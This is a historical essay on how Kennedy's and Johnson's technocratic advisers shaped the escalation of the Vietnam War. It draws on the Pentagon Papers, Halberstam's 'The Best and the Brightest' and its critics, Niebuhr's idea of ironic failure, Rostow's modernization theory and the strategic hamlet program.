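# Technocratic Liberal Idealism and the Escalation of the Vietnam War

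## The advisers, the war and the idea of ironic failure

Between 1961 and 1968, the American force in South Vietnam grew from several hundred military advisers to more than half a million troops. Presidents John F. Kennedy and Lyndon B. Johnson made the decisions, but a small group of senior officials, most of them civilians with outstanding academic or business records, framed the choices. Much of what the public knows about how these men worked comes from the Pentagon Papers, a secret Defense Department history that leaked in 1971, and *The Best and the Brightest*, which the journalist David Halberstam published in 1972.

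Historians often call such men technocrats, meaning officials whose authority rests on technical or analytical skill rather than on election or long experience of the place they help govern. Many of them were also liberal idealists, who believed that American power, guided by reason and good intentions, could protect and improve other societies. A decade before the war, the theologian Reinhold Niebuhr (1952) described the roots of this belief in *The Irony of American History*. He wrote that liberals traced evil to social institutions, ignorance or some other defect that people could manage. He thought it lucky that nobody had a plan to give real power to America's would-be "philosopher-scientist-kings".

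### The two Vietnams

France ruled Vietnam as a colony and fought from 1946 to 1954 to keep it from the Viet Minh, a communist-led independence movement under Ho Chi Minh. President Truman began to help pay for the French war in 1950, and by 1953 the United States was paying about three quarters of the cost, according to DiEugenio (2011), in *Halberstam’s ‘Best-Brightest’ Blunder*. After France lost, a peace conference at Geneva in 1954 temporarily split the country at the 17th parallel and set elections for 1956 to reunite it. Ho's government took the North, with Hanoi as its capital. In the South, the United States backed Ngo Dinh Diem, a Catholic politician, who refused to hold the elections, which American officials had expected Ho to win.

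By 1960 Diem faced an armed rebellion by southern insurgents under communist leadership, whom the Americans called the Viet Cong, meaning Vietnamese communists. Sheehan (1971), in the article that opened the *New York Times* series on the Pentagon Papers, reported that intercepted radio traffic had convinced Johnson's officials that Hanoi directed the rebellion. Intelligence analysts did not deny the link, but they judged that communist strength came mainly from within the South, from the movement's social aims and its part in the struggle against France. If they were right, pressure on Hanoi could not end the war in the South.

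American policy started from containment, the aim of stopping communism from spreading beyond the countries it already held. In January 1961 a report by Edward Lansdale, an intelligence officer who had helped put Diem in power, warned Kennedy that the rest of Southeast Asia would fall easily if Vietnam did. According to Sheehan's summary, the Pentagon's historians suggested that the motive was at first containment and later the defense of American power, influence and prestige, and that conditions inside Vietnam mattered little in either period.

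### The seven advisers

Robert McNamara ran the Defense Department from January 1961 to February 1968. He had taught at Harvard Business School, analyzed statistics for the Army Air Forces during the Second World War and risen through the Ford Motor Company. He had been Ford's president for only a few weeks when Kennedy recruited him. John McNaughton, a Harvard law professor, became his assistant secretary for international security affairs in 1964, which made him the Pentagon's chief civilian planner on Vietnam. McNaughton died in a plane crash in July 1967.

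McGeorge Bundy left Harvard, where he had become dean of the Faculty of Arts and Sciences at thirty-four, to serve as national security adviser. He stayed in the post until early 1966. (His elder brother William, who handled East Asia at the State Department from 1964, appears in many of the same documents.) Bundy's first deputy was Walt Rostow, an economist who had studied at Yale and Oxford and taught at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Kennedy moved Rostow to the State Department's planning staff in late 1961, and Johnson brought him back in 1966 to replace Bundy.

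Dean Rusk was Secretary of State for all eight years. A former Rhodes Scholar, he had overseen Far Eastern affairs at the State Department when the Korean War broke out, and then led the Rockefeller Foundation. His deputy from late 1961 to 1966 was George Ball, an international lawyer who had helped direct the American survey of what bombing had done to Germany. Ball was the only one of the seven who argued steadily against a larger war.

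Maxwell Taylor was the only soldier among the advisers. He had commanded the 101st Airborne Division in Europe and served as Army chief of staff before retiring in 1959. Kennedy recalled him in 1961 and made him chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff in 1962. He was ambassador to South Vietnam from mid-1964 to mid-1965.

Nearly all the men in the larger group Halberstam wrote about had attended Harvard, Yale or Oxford, according to EBSCO's *Halberstam publishes The Best and the Brightest*. Of these seven, only Ball, who studied at Northwestern, and Taylor, who graduated from West Point, had not. None of the seven had specialized in Vietnam.

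### From advisers to an army

DiEugenio puts the American presence in 1960 at about 700 advisers. The figures below are the Defense Department's year-end strengths in South Vietnam, rounded.

| Year | American troops | Main decisions and events |
|---|---|---|
| 1961 | 3,200 | In November Kennedy refuses to send combat units but approves many more advisers and support troops. |
| 1962 | 11,300 | The advisory force grows. South Vietnam starts to move villagers into fortified "strategic hamlets". |
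| 1963 | 16,300 | In November South Vietnamese generals overthrow and kill Diem, with American encouragement. An assassin kills Kennedy three weeks later and Johnson takes office. |
| 1964 | 23,300 | In February Johnson starts covert raids on the North. In August, after naval clashes in the Tonkin Gulf, he orders air strikes and Congress authorizes the use of force. |
| 1965 | 184,300 | Sustained bombing of the North begins. Marines land at Da Nang in March, and in July Johnson commits a large ground army. |
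| 1966 | 385,300 | The ground force doubles. American planes attack fuel depots near Hanoi and the port of Haiphong. |
| 1967 | 485,600 | Johnson grants his generals fewer reinforcements than they ask for. In November he announces that McNamara will leave. |
| 1968 | 536,100 | The communists' Tet Offensive strikes towns across the South. In March Johnson cuts back the bombing and says he will not run again. Peace talks open in Paris. |

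Historians disagree about Kennedy's place in this sequence. The Pentagon Papers concluded that he turned a "limited-risk gamble" into a "broad commitment", which left Johnson with a choice between more war and withdrawal. DiEugenio counters that Kennedy turned down at least eight requests for combat troops in 1961 and later told McNamara to plan a withdrawal. Both accounts fit the table. Kennedy refused to send an army, but the number of Americans in Vietnam still rose about fivefold between the end of 1961 and the end of 1963.

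The war went on for years after Johnson left office. President Nixon withdrew the last American combat forces in 1973 under a peace agreement signed in Paris, and in April 1975 the North Vietnamese army took Saigon. The United States had fought to keep South Vietnam free of communist rule, so it lost by its own standard.

About 58,000 Americans died in the war. The Vietnamese toll is less certain. In 1995 the Hanoi government reported that 1.1 million communist fighters and about 2 million civilians had died. At least 200,000 South Vietnamese soldiers also died. Estimates based on population surveys range from about one million to nearly four million deaths, partly because they cover different years. Even the lowest of these totals is many times the American toll, yet American books about the advisers often mention only the American deaths.

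### The Pentagon Papers

On June 17, 1967, McNamara ordered a study of American involvement in Vietnam since the Second World War. Leslie Gelb, a young official in McNaughton's part of the Pentagon, ran it. His instructions were to be "encyclopedic and objective", to use six people and to finish in three months. In *Final Report OSD Vietnam Task Force & Index*, Gelb (1969) told McNamara's successor, Clark Clifford, that the study had taken a year and a half and thirty-six people, who stayed an average of four months each. They came from the armed services, the State Department, the Pentagon and think tanks, and few were trained historians.

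The task began as a handwritten list of about a hundred questions. Gelb (1984) recalled in *Interview I* that only sixteen to twenty concerned history, and the rest were hard questions about the current war, such as whether the counts of enemy dead were reliable. Gelb's team decided that it could not answer these without going back through the files, so the answers became historical essays based on documents. The study ran to about 7,000 pages, 3,000 of analysis and 4,000 of documents. Gelb's memo gives forty-three volumes, but the attached outline adds up to forty-seven with the index, matching the official count.

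The choice of files matters more than the study's size for understanding what the advisers thought. The team had full access to the files of McNamara's office, received material from the Central Intelligence Agency and saw some State Department cables and memoranda. It had no access to White House files and was under orders not to interview the main participants. The files were rich from 1961 on, but many earlier papers had disappeared. Gelb warned Clifford that the method was bound to produce distortions, since a memo in a file might have shaped a decision or might never have left the building.

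Gelb later played down the gap in White House records. Most memos to the president came from the departments, which kept copies, so in his view the team missed little beyond the covering notes that Bundy and Rostow attached when they passed papers on. But an adviser uses a covering note to tell a president what to make of a paper, so the missing notes were a larger loss than Gelb suggested. The files also could not contain what Rusk told Johnson over breakfast, though Gelb believed that Rusk said much the same in private as in public.

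McNamara never explained to Gelb why he wanted the study. When it became public, he told Rusk he had asked only for a collection of documents, but told other callers the historians had done exactly what he wanted. Some of the staff suspected the questions were meant to help Johnson's re-election, while others suspected McNamara wanted the answers for his friend Robert Kennedy. Gelb took the finished volumes to McNamara at the World Bank in early 1969, and McNamara looked them over and told him to take them back.

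Daniel Ellsberg made the study public. He had worked for McNaughton in 1964 and 1965 and on the study in 1967, and he had access to a set at the RAND Corporation, a think tank that did research for the Pentagon. By 1969 he had turned against the war, and that October he and a friend, Anthony Russo, began to photocopy the volumes. Ellsberg first looked for a member of Congress to release them, because a clause of the Constitution protects what members say there. By Ellsberg's own account, *Daniel Ellsberg’s Relations with Neil Sheehan, as Told in “Secrets”*, two senators, George McGovern and Charles Mathias, each read him the clause. Neither put the study on the record. In March 1971 he turned to Sheehan, and on June 13 the *New York Times* began to publish the study.

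The Nixon administration won a court order that stopped the series after three articles. Ellsberg gave copies to other newspapers, and on June 30 the Supreme Court ruled six to three that the government had not justified the ban. Prosecutors charged Ellsberg and Russo with theft and espionage, but a judge dismissed the case in 1973 after learning that White House agents had burgled the office of Ellsberg's psychiatrist.

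The newspapers printed only a small part of the text. Ellsberg and Russo had also held back the volumes on peace negotiations. The government released the whole report in June 2011. According to the National Archives (2011), about a third of it was missing from the fullest version in common use.

### Halberstam's book

In *The best and the brightest*, Halberstam (1972) blamed the war largely on the overconfidence of gifted men. He had reported from Saigon for the *New York Times* and won a Pulitzer Prize for it in 1964. His dispatches annoyed Kennedy so much that the president asked the paper's publisher to move him, according to PBS's *Reporting America At War*. Halberstam began the book after writing a magazine profile of Bundy and spent four years on it.

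Halberstam conducted about 500 interviews by his own count. The book has a six-page bibliography but no footnotes, and he did not list the people he interviewed. He explained in an author's note that politics had strained relations between writers and their sources, and that a grand jury had subpoenaed him in the Pentagon Papers case. That was a fair reason in 1972, but later readers still cannot check much of what he wrote, a complaint the novelist Mary McCarthy made at once in The New York Review of Books. DiEugenio, a hostile critic who thinks the book is unfair to Kennedy, is right that many officials were by then also eager to rescue their reputations.

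In one of the best-known stories in Halberstam's book, McNamara is seven hours into a slide show on military supplies when he stops the projector because slide 869 contradicts slide 11. Rufus Phillips, an American aid official who was in the room, later told the same story with slides 319 and 5. The event happened, and both versions make the same point, but the details changed in the retelling. Gelb also misremembered. In 1984 he dated his assignment to the autumn of 1967, but McNaughton, who gave it to him, was dead by then. Halberstam is therefore more reliable on character and reputation than on who knew what in which month. The dated documents are safer for that, as long as one remembers whose files they came from.

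### Niebuhr's irony

Niebuhr's idea of irony is stricter than the common one. People often call the defeat of such able men ironic, usually meaning only that it was surprising. In his preface, Niebuhr describes irony as a mismatch that at first seems accidental, and may even be funny, until a closer look reveals a hidden link between its two parts. A virtue becomes a vice through some defect in the virtue, or strength becomes weakness because it has made its owner vain. The case that best fits the advisers is wisdom that "becomes folly because it does not know its own limits".

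The people involved bear some responsibility for an ironic failure, but not for a plain misfortune, which Niebuhr calls pathos. But he ties that responsibility to "an unconscious weakness rather than to a conscious resolution". In a tragedy, by contrast, the actor knowingly does evil, or gives up something valuable, for a good he thinks greater. Niebuhr's example was keeping the peace by threatening to use atomic bombs.

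Niebuhr was writing about the Cold War in general, before any American troops were fighting in Vietnam, and he thought the United States had to use its power. He knew Arthur Schlesinger Jr., the Harvard historian who later joined Kennedy's White House staff, and thanks him for reading most of the book's chapters.

His definition sets two conditions for calling the American failure in Vietnam ironic. The advisers' strengths, such as their skill at analysis or their confidence in reason, must have caused the failure, and the advisers must not have seen this at the time. The first condition fails if any American government would have lost the same war, however modest its officials. The second fails if the advisers knew that the odds were poor and went on for the sake of a cause or a reputation, in which case their story is closer to tragedy or to something less flattering.

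Niebuhr adds that irony cannot last once people see their own part in it. They must then either give up the pretension or cling to it more desperately, and if they cling to it, the irony turns into evil. The dates on the documents therefore matter, because an adviser could be unaware of his part in 1961 but not in 1966. McNamara is hard to place because in June 1967, when the Pentagon began asking its own historians whether it could believe the body counts, he still had nearly 450,000 troops in the field and eight months left in office.

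## How the advisers were chosen and how they saw themselves

According to *American Mandarins* (The American Scholar, 2022), Halberstam wanted to know why men "said to be the ablest to serve in government in this century" had produced what he considered the worst American tragedy since the Civil War. He worked toward an answer in two profiles for Harper's Magazine, *The very expensive education of McGeorge Bundy* (1969) and *The programming of Robert McNamara* (1971). In the book that followed, he argued that Kennedy chose men for their general brilliance, and that they had succeeded so often elsewhere that they expected to succeed in Vietnam, a country they knew little about. He also argued that they had no patience with slower officials who knew it better.

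### Recruiting for brilliance

Halberstam opens with a meeting in December 1960 between Kennedy and Robert Lovett, a New York banker who had been Truman's last secretary of defense. Kennedy offered him a choice of the State Department, the Defense Department or the Treasury. Lovett declined, citing ill health, and suggested other people, among them Rusk and McNamara, neither of whom Kennedy had met. The recruiters chose McNamara before they chose his job, and Kennedy's brother-in-law offered him either the Treasury or Defense. McNamara protested that he was not qualified for Defense, and Kennedy replied that there was no school for presidents either.

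*American Mandarins* describes a standard career for such advisers. They went to one of a few private colleges, often won a Rhodes Scholarship, and then waited in a law firm, university or foundation until a president called. Their main skill was talking well about any subject. The journalist Walter Lippmann, an early example, had imagined in the 1920s that panels of specialists would supply governments with knowledge, and that generalists like himself would carry the specialists' conclusions to the people in power. On Vietnam, Kennedy had plenty of generalists but hardly any specialists to inform them.

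Petzold's *Summer Reading* (2007) highlights Halberstam's description of McNamara as "the can-do man". McNamara had come to Ford as an outsider and mastered the company through its figures, and Bundy had become a Harvard dean without a graduate degree. Both men had learned from experience that a newcomer with a good mind could overtake people who had spent their lives in a field, and they had no reason to think Asia would be different. The Harvard Crimson's *The Whiz Kids Go to War* (1972), an enthusiastic review of Halberstam's book, also credits McNamara with a less attractive talent, "a remarkable ability to convince other people of things he did not believe himself".

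The press encouraged them. The columnist Joseph Kraft praised Bundy with lines from *Paradise Lost* about a statesman with "princely counsel in his face". The American Scholar points out that Milton was describing Beelzebub, Satan's chief adviser. They kept congratulating themselves during the war. In February 1965, Bundy assured Johnson that he was right to call the Americans in Vietnam his "first team".

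The best evidence of impatience is Richard Holbrooke's recollection of a dinner with Bundy in Saigon, which Infoproc's *Best and brightest McGeorge Bundy* (2008) reprints. Holbrooke, then a young American official in Vietnam, recalled that the other guests were less intelligent than Bundy but lived in the country and knew things he did not. Bundy cut them off or ignored them if they could not put their views quickly and cleverly. Holbrooke later wrote an essay called "The Smartest Man in the Room Is Not Always Right" with that evening in mind. His memory may have sharpened over forty years, but he admired Bundy's mind and had no obvious reason to invent the scene.

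In the most famous story in Halberstam's book, Vice President Lyndon Johnson came away dazzled from his first Cabinet meeting and told his mentor Sam Rayburn, the Speaker of the House, how bright they all were. Rayburn answered that he would feel much better "if just one of them had run for sheriff once". Halberstam later called this his favorite story in the book because it showed the difference between intelligence and wisdom, in a passage reproduced in Straight Line Logic's *He Said That?* (2017). A candidate for sheriff has to ask for votes that people can refuse him, and he learns that they may reject a sensible plan for reasons he had not considered.

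Rayburn died in November 1961, so the story reached Halberstam years later through someone he does not name. Taken literally, the remark was wrong, since three former governors sat in Kennedy's first Cabinet. It fits the foreign-policy officials better, though Rusk's first deputy, Chester Bowles, had been governor of Connecticut, a congressman and ambassador to India. His colleagues thought him long-winded, and Kennedy replaced him with Ball by the end of 1961.

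Electoral experience did not reliably make leaders cautious about Vietnam. According to notes that DiEugenio cites from a White House debate in November 1961, Kennedy pointed out that the French had spent millions fighting the Vietnamese without success. He called the conflict obscure and doubted that he could explain it even to his own party. Rusk, McNamara and Bundy tried to steer him away from these points. Kennedy had won five elections to Congress and showed the kind of caution Rayburn had in mind, but Johnson, who had won even more elections, sent combat troops.

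### What the advisers did not know

None of the seven spoke Vietnamese. More seriously, they had little sense of why a villager might side with the Viet Cong, how much standing the communists had won by defeating France, or how Diem, a Catholic funded by the United States, looked to a mostly non-Catholic peasantry.

In a talk recorded in 1968, *As we see it* (American Archive of Public Broadcasting), Halberstam gave an example of the reasoning the advisers missed. In 1962 Pham Van Dong, the prime minister of North Vietnam, told the French journalist and historian Bernard Fall that Diem was unpopular, so the Americans had to give him aid. The aid made him look dependent on them, which made him less popular, so they had to give him more. An adviser who measured American help by its quantity would think each increase made Diem stronger. Dong was hardly a neutral witness, but his argument required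 no secret information, only some familiarity with Vietnamese politics.

### The China specialists

The State Department had once employed diplomats who had seen something similar in China. During the Second World War John Service, John Paton Davies and others reported that Chiang Kai-shek's Nationalist government, an American ally, was corrupt and losing public support. They thought the communists might well win a civil war, and in 1949 the communists did. Republicans then demanded to know who had "lost" China. From 1950 Senator Joseph McCarthy claimed that communists in the State Department were responsible.

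In 1951 Truman's secretary of state, Dean Acheson, dismissed Service after a loyalty board found "reasonable doubt" about him. The Supreme Court ordered his reinstatement in 1957. O. Edmund Clubb won his appeal against a similar finding but retired in 1952 when the department gave him a minor post. John Foster Dulles, who succeeded Acheson, forced John Carter Vincent to retire in 1953 and dismissed Davies in 1954. The board that heard Davies's case objected to his judgment, discretion and reliability but did not call him disloyal. Davies moved to Peru and went into the furniture business.

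The purge removed experts on China rather than Vietnam, on which the department had very few. But these men had watched a well-armed American client lose to a rural communist movement because too few of its own people would fight for it. McNamara later accepted part of this argument. In his 1995 memoir he named Davies, Service and Vincent, and wrote that without such men he had badly misread China's aims.

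Those who stayed also learned from the purge. The diplomats who predicted Chiang's defeat had been right, and their careers had ended anyway. An officer in Saigon in 1963 who thought Diem was losing could conclude that saying so might end his own career. Rusk, who ran the department's Far Eastern bureau in 1950 and 1951, had adapted early. In a speech in May 1951 he suggested that Mao's government might be a Russian colonial regime, and ten years later he became secretary of state. Journalists came under the same pressure. When Halberstam reported in 1963 that Diem's government was failing, the columnist Joseph Alsop, a former champion of Chiang, described an unnamed young *New York Times* reporter as a defeatist.

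Washington still received pessimistic analysis in the 1960s. The Pentagon Papers show that CIA estimates on Vietnam were generally quite accurate, as the novelist Mary McCarthy noted in The New York Review of Books. She credited Halberstam with discovering that in early 1965 two such estimates left the Saigon embassy without the paragraphs warning that the enemy would respond to bombing by escalating, but she doubted that those paragraphs would have changed anything. The purge explains why so few senior officials could speak with authority about Asian communism, but it does much less to explain why presidents and their advisers discounted the warnings they did receive.

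### The book and its critics

Halberstam's *The Best and the Brightest* sold nearly 1.8 million copies, and according to DiEugenio, Mary McCarthy's January 1973 review was the one notable exception to the praise. Her most damaging charge was that the advisers had never been brilliant. She thought they were mostly "pale fish out of university think tanks", unlike the independent minds around Franklin Roosevelt. McCarthy wrote that Kennedy had brought "packaged ideology" to Washington from departments of political science, and that Halberstam had believed the administration's advertising. *The Best and the Brainiest* (1973), a note in Partisan Review, also described most of the advisers as academic experts who had never shown any breadth of political thought.

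Halberstam's defenders can answer, in part, that he meant the title ironically, as Time's *The Best and the Brightest by David Halberstam* (2011) insists, and that he wrote of men *said* to be the ablest. But his book still depends on the reader being impressed by them. If McCarthy was right, the failure was not ironic in Niebuhr's sense, because it came from a reputation for ability rather than ability itself. The evidence partly supports both views. McNamara could spot a contradiction among hundreds of slides, and even Holbrooke, who thought Bundy dangerously detached, had no doubt that Bundy was brilliant. These men were quick and analytical, and their admirers assumed that they had political judgment as well.

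McCarthy also objected to explaining a war by the characters of a few men. She found Halberstam inconsistent, because he often wrote that someone "would" do or "was to" do a thing, as though it were fated, yet also lamented what might have happened if Kennedy or Johnson had listened to Bowles or Ball. Rusk, who had not read the book, dismissed it as "amateur psychiatry" in Time's *Some of the book's prime targets comment*. James Thomson, who had served on Bundy's staff, wrote more gently in Thomson (1996), *A Memory of Mcgeorge Bundy*, that both Bundy and the circumstances were more complex than they appeared in his obituaries.

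Halberstam did discuss causes larger than character, including the Cold War, the "loss" of China and the demoralized foreign service, and McCarthy acknowledged this. Alan Jacobs, a literary critic who reread Halberstam after some forty years and found him overrated, noticed that he shows very different people caught up in the same momentum. This is a fair defense of Halberstam, but it weakens his thesis about brilliance, because the same momentum could have carried less clever men into the war. The thesis is weaker still because the war went on after Bundy and Rostow had left office, by 1969, and because some men of the same class refused to take part. John McCloy, a Harvard-trained lawyer and perhaps the most eminent adviser of the older generation, turned down the post of ambassador in Saigon although Johnson called him "yellow", according to The American Scholar. Halberstam paid little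 attention to such doubters.

Halberstam's early views also count against his later argument. In *The Making of a Quagmire* (1965), he described Vietnam as one of perhaps five or six nations truly vital to American interests and wrote that pulling out would dishonor the United States. He knew Saigon and the countryside at first hand and still thought the war worth fighting, so knowing Vietnam was not enough to make someone reject the advisers' main assumption. DiEugenio complains that Halberstam then blamed others for a war he had wanted them to fight harder. But changing one's mind in response to evidence is no fault, and a 1965 notice in The New York Review of Books credited him with trying to report truthfully despite official opposition.

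The last complaint is that the book barely covers the Vietnamese. DiEugenio counts nineteen pages on the eleven years of American involvement before Kennedy, and fewer than two on how the United States set up Diem's government. Halberstam could reply that he was writing about Washington and had covered Diem at length in the earlier book. North Vietnam had also refused to let him visit, and Hanoi's files were closed. These are good excuses for a journalist in 1972, but the argument is still incomplete. To show that the advisers' flaws lost the war, Halberstam would have had to show that Hanoi could have lost it, or that some government in Saigon could have held the South with American help.

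### Hard-headed men and Niebuhr's readers

Few of the advisers would have called themselves idealists, though the label fits because they trusted trained reason to manage the politics of another society. In Washington in 1961, people associated the word with Bowles, and they admired toughness. McCarthy mocked the academics among the advisers for their pride in "ruthless" thinking about political "realities", but they could sound tough and still hold this idealistic belief.

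Niebuhr had attacked the same belief thirty years earlier. *The Humility of Restraint* (Chivvis, 2021) describes his disagreement with the philosopher John Dewey, who hoped that people would build up social science as they had built up physics. Niebuhr replied that the two differed in kind, because society consists of people pursuing their own interests, and interests also distort the reasoning of those who study it. As a young pastor in Detroit, he had also complained that men with a genius for mechanics, like Henry Ford, whose company McNamara later ran, had suddenly become the arbiters of hundreds of thousands of lives. In 1973 Mary McCarthy criticized the advisers in terms much like Niebuhr's, for their "faith in the factuality of the social sciences".

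Cold War liberals nonetheless regarded Niebuhr as one of their own. *American Innocence* (Fredericks, 2014) recounts that he helped found Americans for Democratic Action, a group of anti-communist liberals, with Arthur Schlesinger Jr., Eleanor Roosevelt and the union leader Walter Reuther. Schlesinger is the clearest example of a Niebuhr reader on Kennedy's staff, and *Illusions of Managing History* (Bacevich, 2008) describes him as a great admirer. But Schlesinger had little to do with planning the war, and he published a book criticizing it in 1967. Niebuhr's link to the seven advisers is much weaker. Bundy or Rusk may well have read him, as many educated Protestants of their age did, but his influence on the thinking of any of the seven remains unproven. Claims that the war's planners were Niebuhr's disciples usually rest on his friendship with Schlesinger.

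Johnson awarded Niebuhr the Presidential Medal of Freedom in September 1964, a month after the first air strikes on the North. Niebuhr soon turned against the war, and Fredericks calls him an outspoken opponent. In 1967 Niebuhr wrote the foreword to a pamphlet containing Martin Luther King Jr.'s speech against the war, and defended King's right and duty to speak as a religious leader. His opposition carried some weight because he was neither a pacifist nor soft on communism, having argued for fighting Hitler and containing Stalin.

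Niebuhr's ideas were therefore well known to the liberals around Kennedy and Johnson, but this did not prevent the war. Part of the reason may be that he taught two lessons, and a reader could accept one without the other. He held that justice between nations always depends partly on force, which suited men who wanted to stand firm in Asia. He also held that nations deceive themselves about their own motives, a lesson officials find easier to apply to an enemy than to their own recommendations. In his reply to Fredericks, Bacevich compares Niebuhr's advice to a flashing yellow light, which signals caution but not when to go, how fast or in which direction. The advisers believed they were being careful, and they took their middle course between withdrawal and all-out war as a sign of prudence.

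## Development theory and the strategic hamlets

Walt Rostow's theory of how poor countries grow rich gave the advisers a method for acting on their good intentions. He had studied how Britain industrialized, and in the 1950s he and his colleagues in Massachusetts tried to use that kind of history to advise on foreign aid. Their approach, modernization theory, holds that all societies follow roughly the same path from tradition to modernity, and that their economies, governments and ways of thinking change together.

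### Rostow's five stages

In *The Stages of Economic Growth*, Rostow (1960) placed every society in one of five stages. In a traditional society, people lack modern science, so output per head is limited and most resources go into farming. In the second stage, the preconditions for take-off, banks appear, some people get a modern education and a central state takes power from regional landowners. During take-off, investment rises from about 5 percent of national income to 10 percent or more, and growth becomes normal. About sixty years after take-off begins, a country reaches maturity, when it has the skills to make almost anything it chooses. The final stage is high mass consumption, when cars and household appliances become widespread.

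The book's subtitle was "A Non-Communist Manifesto". Marx had also described history as a series of stages, but his led to communism. According to the encyclopedia article *Development Doctrine and Modernization Theory*, Marx and Lenin had attacked advanced nations' claim to act as trustees for others, and the attack appealed so strongly to rebels in the colonies that American theorists set out to answer it.

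Rostow thought countries in the second stage were the most exposed to communism, which he called a disease of the transition. In June 1961 he told a graduating class at the Army's special warfare school that communists were "scavengers of the modernization process". He thought they could win while old loyalties were breaking down and the new state was still weak, but not once growth took hold. Outsiders therefore had to protect such a country until then and supply it with money and skills. Rostow also believed that change had usually begun with the intrusion of a more advanced society, so he saw nothing odd in foreigners directing it.

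The theory explained why a communist movement might find recruits but gave little weight to their own reasons for joining. It also fitted Vietnam worse than Rostow supposed. He wrote that building a national state was a decisive step in the second stage, often achieved through a nationalist coalition against a colonial power. In Vietnam, the communists had led that coalition. He also listed communist China, alongside India, among the countries that had begun their take-off in the 1950s. By Rostow's account, Ho Chi Minh might therefore have been a modernizer too.

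### The Taylor-Rostow report

In October 1961, after a run of Viet Cong successes, Kennedy sent Taylor and Rostow to South Vietnam. In the letter that opens *Report on General Taylor's Mission to South Vietnam*, Taylor (1961) expressed "outrage" that guerrillas were burdening a country only seven years old and facing the "transition to modernization". He thought the odds of success were high if the United States combined its assets properly.

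The report blamed the crisis on two vicious circles. In the first, poor intelligence kept the army on guard duty, which left the villages unprotected, so villagers stopped supplying intelligence. In the second, Diem feared a coup, so he divided power among rivals and shut out educated people, whose complaints made him trust them less. Taylor described him as governing like "an old fashioned Asian ruler", which is close to Rostow's picture of a traditional society.

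Taylor's team proposed a "limited partnership", in which Americans would work beside Vietnamese officials and show them how to do the job. According to Alpha History's *General Taylor's recommendations for Vietnam (1961)*, the team wanted advisers in the ministries and a joint military survey that extended down to the provinces. Taylor also asked for 6,000 to 8,000 troops, whom he proposed to present as flood relief. Kennedy refused the combat troops but accepted most of the rest. The State Department's *Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy in Vietnam* (1961) contains Washington's draft of the letter that Diem was to send Kennedy.

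The weakest part of Taylor's report was its account of the enemy. Taylor wrote that the communists could no longer persuasively claim to be fighting for national independence and relied mainly on terror. He put their willing supporters at no more than 2 percent of the population. Yet the government was losing, even though by his own figures it had about 287,000 regulars, civil guards and militiamen against some 16,500 Viet Cong, or roughly seventeen to one. Taylor attributed this to bad organization, but he may also have underestimated the Viet Cong's support.

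Some officials doubted the approach. Sterling Cottrell, a State Department member of Taylor's mission, warned in an appendix that foreign forces could not win a contest for villages. The economist John Kenneth Galbraith, then ambassador to India, wrote that Diem would not reform "because he cannot", since he would lose office if he shared power. But Kennedy's advisers decided that Diem could reform and probably would.

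### From Malaya to Binh Duong

The partners had no plan for the countryside until Robert Thompson, a British official, supplied one. Thompson had been permanent secretary for defense in Malaya, where the British had beaten a communist rebellion partly by moving about half a million people, most of them ethnic Chinese, into guarded "new villages". According to an account quoted on the website Psywarrior, only six of 582 new villages failed, because the villages were well defended and the settlers received land titles, schools, clinics and electricity.

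Thompson gave Diem a plan for the Mekong Delta, the rice-growing region south of Saigon, in November 1961. According to the Pentagon Papers' *Strategic Hamlet Program, 1961-63*, he wanted to win loyalty rather than kill insurgents, so he chose a populous area where the Viet Cong had few regular units. The approach that Americans adopted from him had a fixed order:

1. Soldiers would clear the insurgents from an area.
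2. Villagers would fortify their hamlets, and police and militia would hold them.
3. Saigon would set up local government, and hamlets would elect their own councils.
4. Schools, clinics and farm aid would follow, and peasants would come to identify with the government that provided them.

American generals disliked the slow pace of Thompson's plan and its emphasis on police. But Roger Hilsman, the State Department's intelligence chief, restated most of the plan for Kennedy, who liked it. McNamara wanted a quick demonstration and told his commanders in December 1961 to "take one place, sweep it and hold it". Diem offered Binh Duong, a province north of Saigon where his government controlled only 10 of 46 villages. Thompson had advised starting where the enemy was weak, so this was nearly the opposite of his plan. The Americans agreed because they had long wanted Diem to take the initiative.

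Operation Sunrise began on March 22, 1962. The Viet Cong withdrew into the jungle. Officials persuaded seventy families to move to the first new hamlet, and soldiers forced another 135 from their homes and burned the houses. The United States had provided $300,000 in local currency to compensate the families, but officials withheld most of it until they were sure the families would stay. Officials found only 120 men of fighting age among the more than two hundred families. Many of the missing men had joined the Viet Cong, willingly or not.

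The French had already moved peasants into secure zones, and in 1959 Diem had launched "agrovilles", towns of 300 to 500 families with schools and services. Peasants resented the long walk to their fields and the separation from their families' graves, and Diem slowed the project in 1960. Many of the settlers in Malaya had been squatters, for whom a title deed was a real gain, whereas Vietnamese farmers usually had ancestral land to lose. The Pentagon Papers concluded that both the Americans and Diem paid this record "scant attention".

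### Why the reports were wrong

On paper, the program grew fast. Saigon reported 1,300 finished hamlets in April 1962 and 3,225 by the end of September, out of 11,316 planned. It claimed that 4.3 million people, a third of the population, lived in them. By mid-1963 the count had passed 7,000 hamlets and eight million people.

Diem's brother Ngo Dinh Nhu ran the program and pressed the province chiefs for results. One coastal province had a goal of 281 hamlets and reported 157 of them complete within two months. Diem appointed the province chiefs himself and could remove them, so they had reason to report a hamlet as complete when they had only put up a fence. Pham Ngoc Thao, a colonel whom Nhu trusted with much of the work, was secretly a communist agent and reportedly pushed for more speed, which the brothers already wanted.

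McNamara had figures that should have made him doubt Saigon's count of finished hamlets. In August 1962, when Saigon was claiming more than 2,500, the Americans were still arguing over who would pay for the wire, weapons and radios. McNamara agreed to buy kits for 1,500 hamlets and asked whether Saigon really needed another 3,500. The materials were only starting to arrive in February 1963. Villagers could make a bamboo fence without American help, but they needed a radio to call for soldiers when the Viet Cong came.

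Honest counts of fences and militia would not have solved the problem, because these were early steps and loyalty was the last. As the Pentagon Papers put it, one could not really know how one was doing "until one was done". American inspectors in Binh Duong asked for aerial surveys and better-prepared sites. They treated each fault as a management problem and assumed that security would lead to support. The advisers' skill at finding what a program lacked did some harm here, because a list of missing supplies gave them plenty to do without asking whether peasants wanted the program.

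The same facts could also support opposite conclusions. The Joint Chiefs noted that the Viet Cong had overrun fewer than 0.2 percent of the hamlets and inferred that people must be finding peace there. Thompson later argued that the Viet Cong left many hamlets alone because they already had agents inside. Bagley (1962) told Taylor in *Memorandum From the Aide to the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs* that officials disagreed considerably about the program and had too little information to settle the matter. That December, according to *This Day In History*, Hilsman's own office warned Rusk that the Viet Cong had expanded considerably while government control had improved only slightly.

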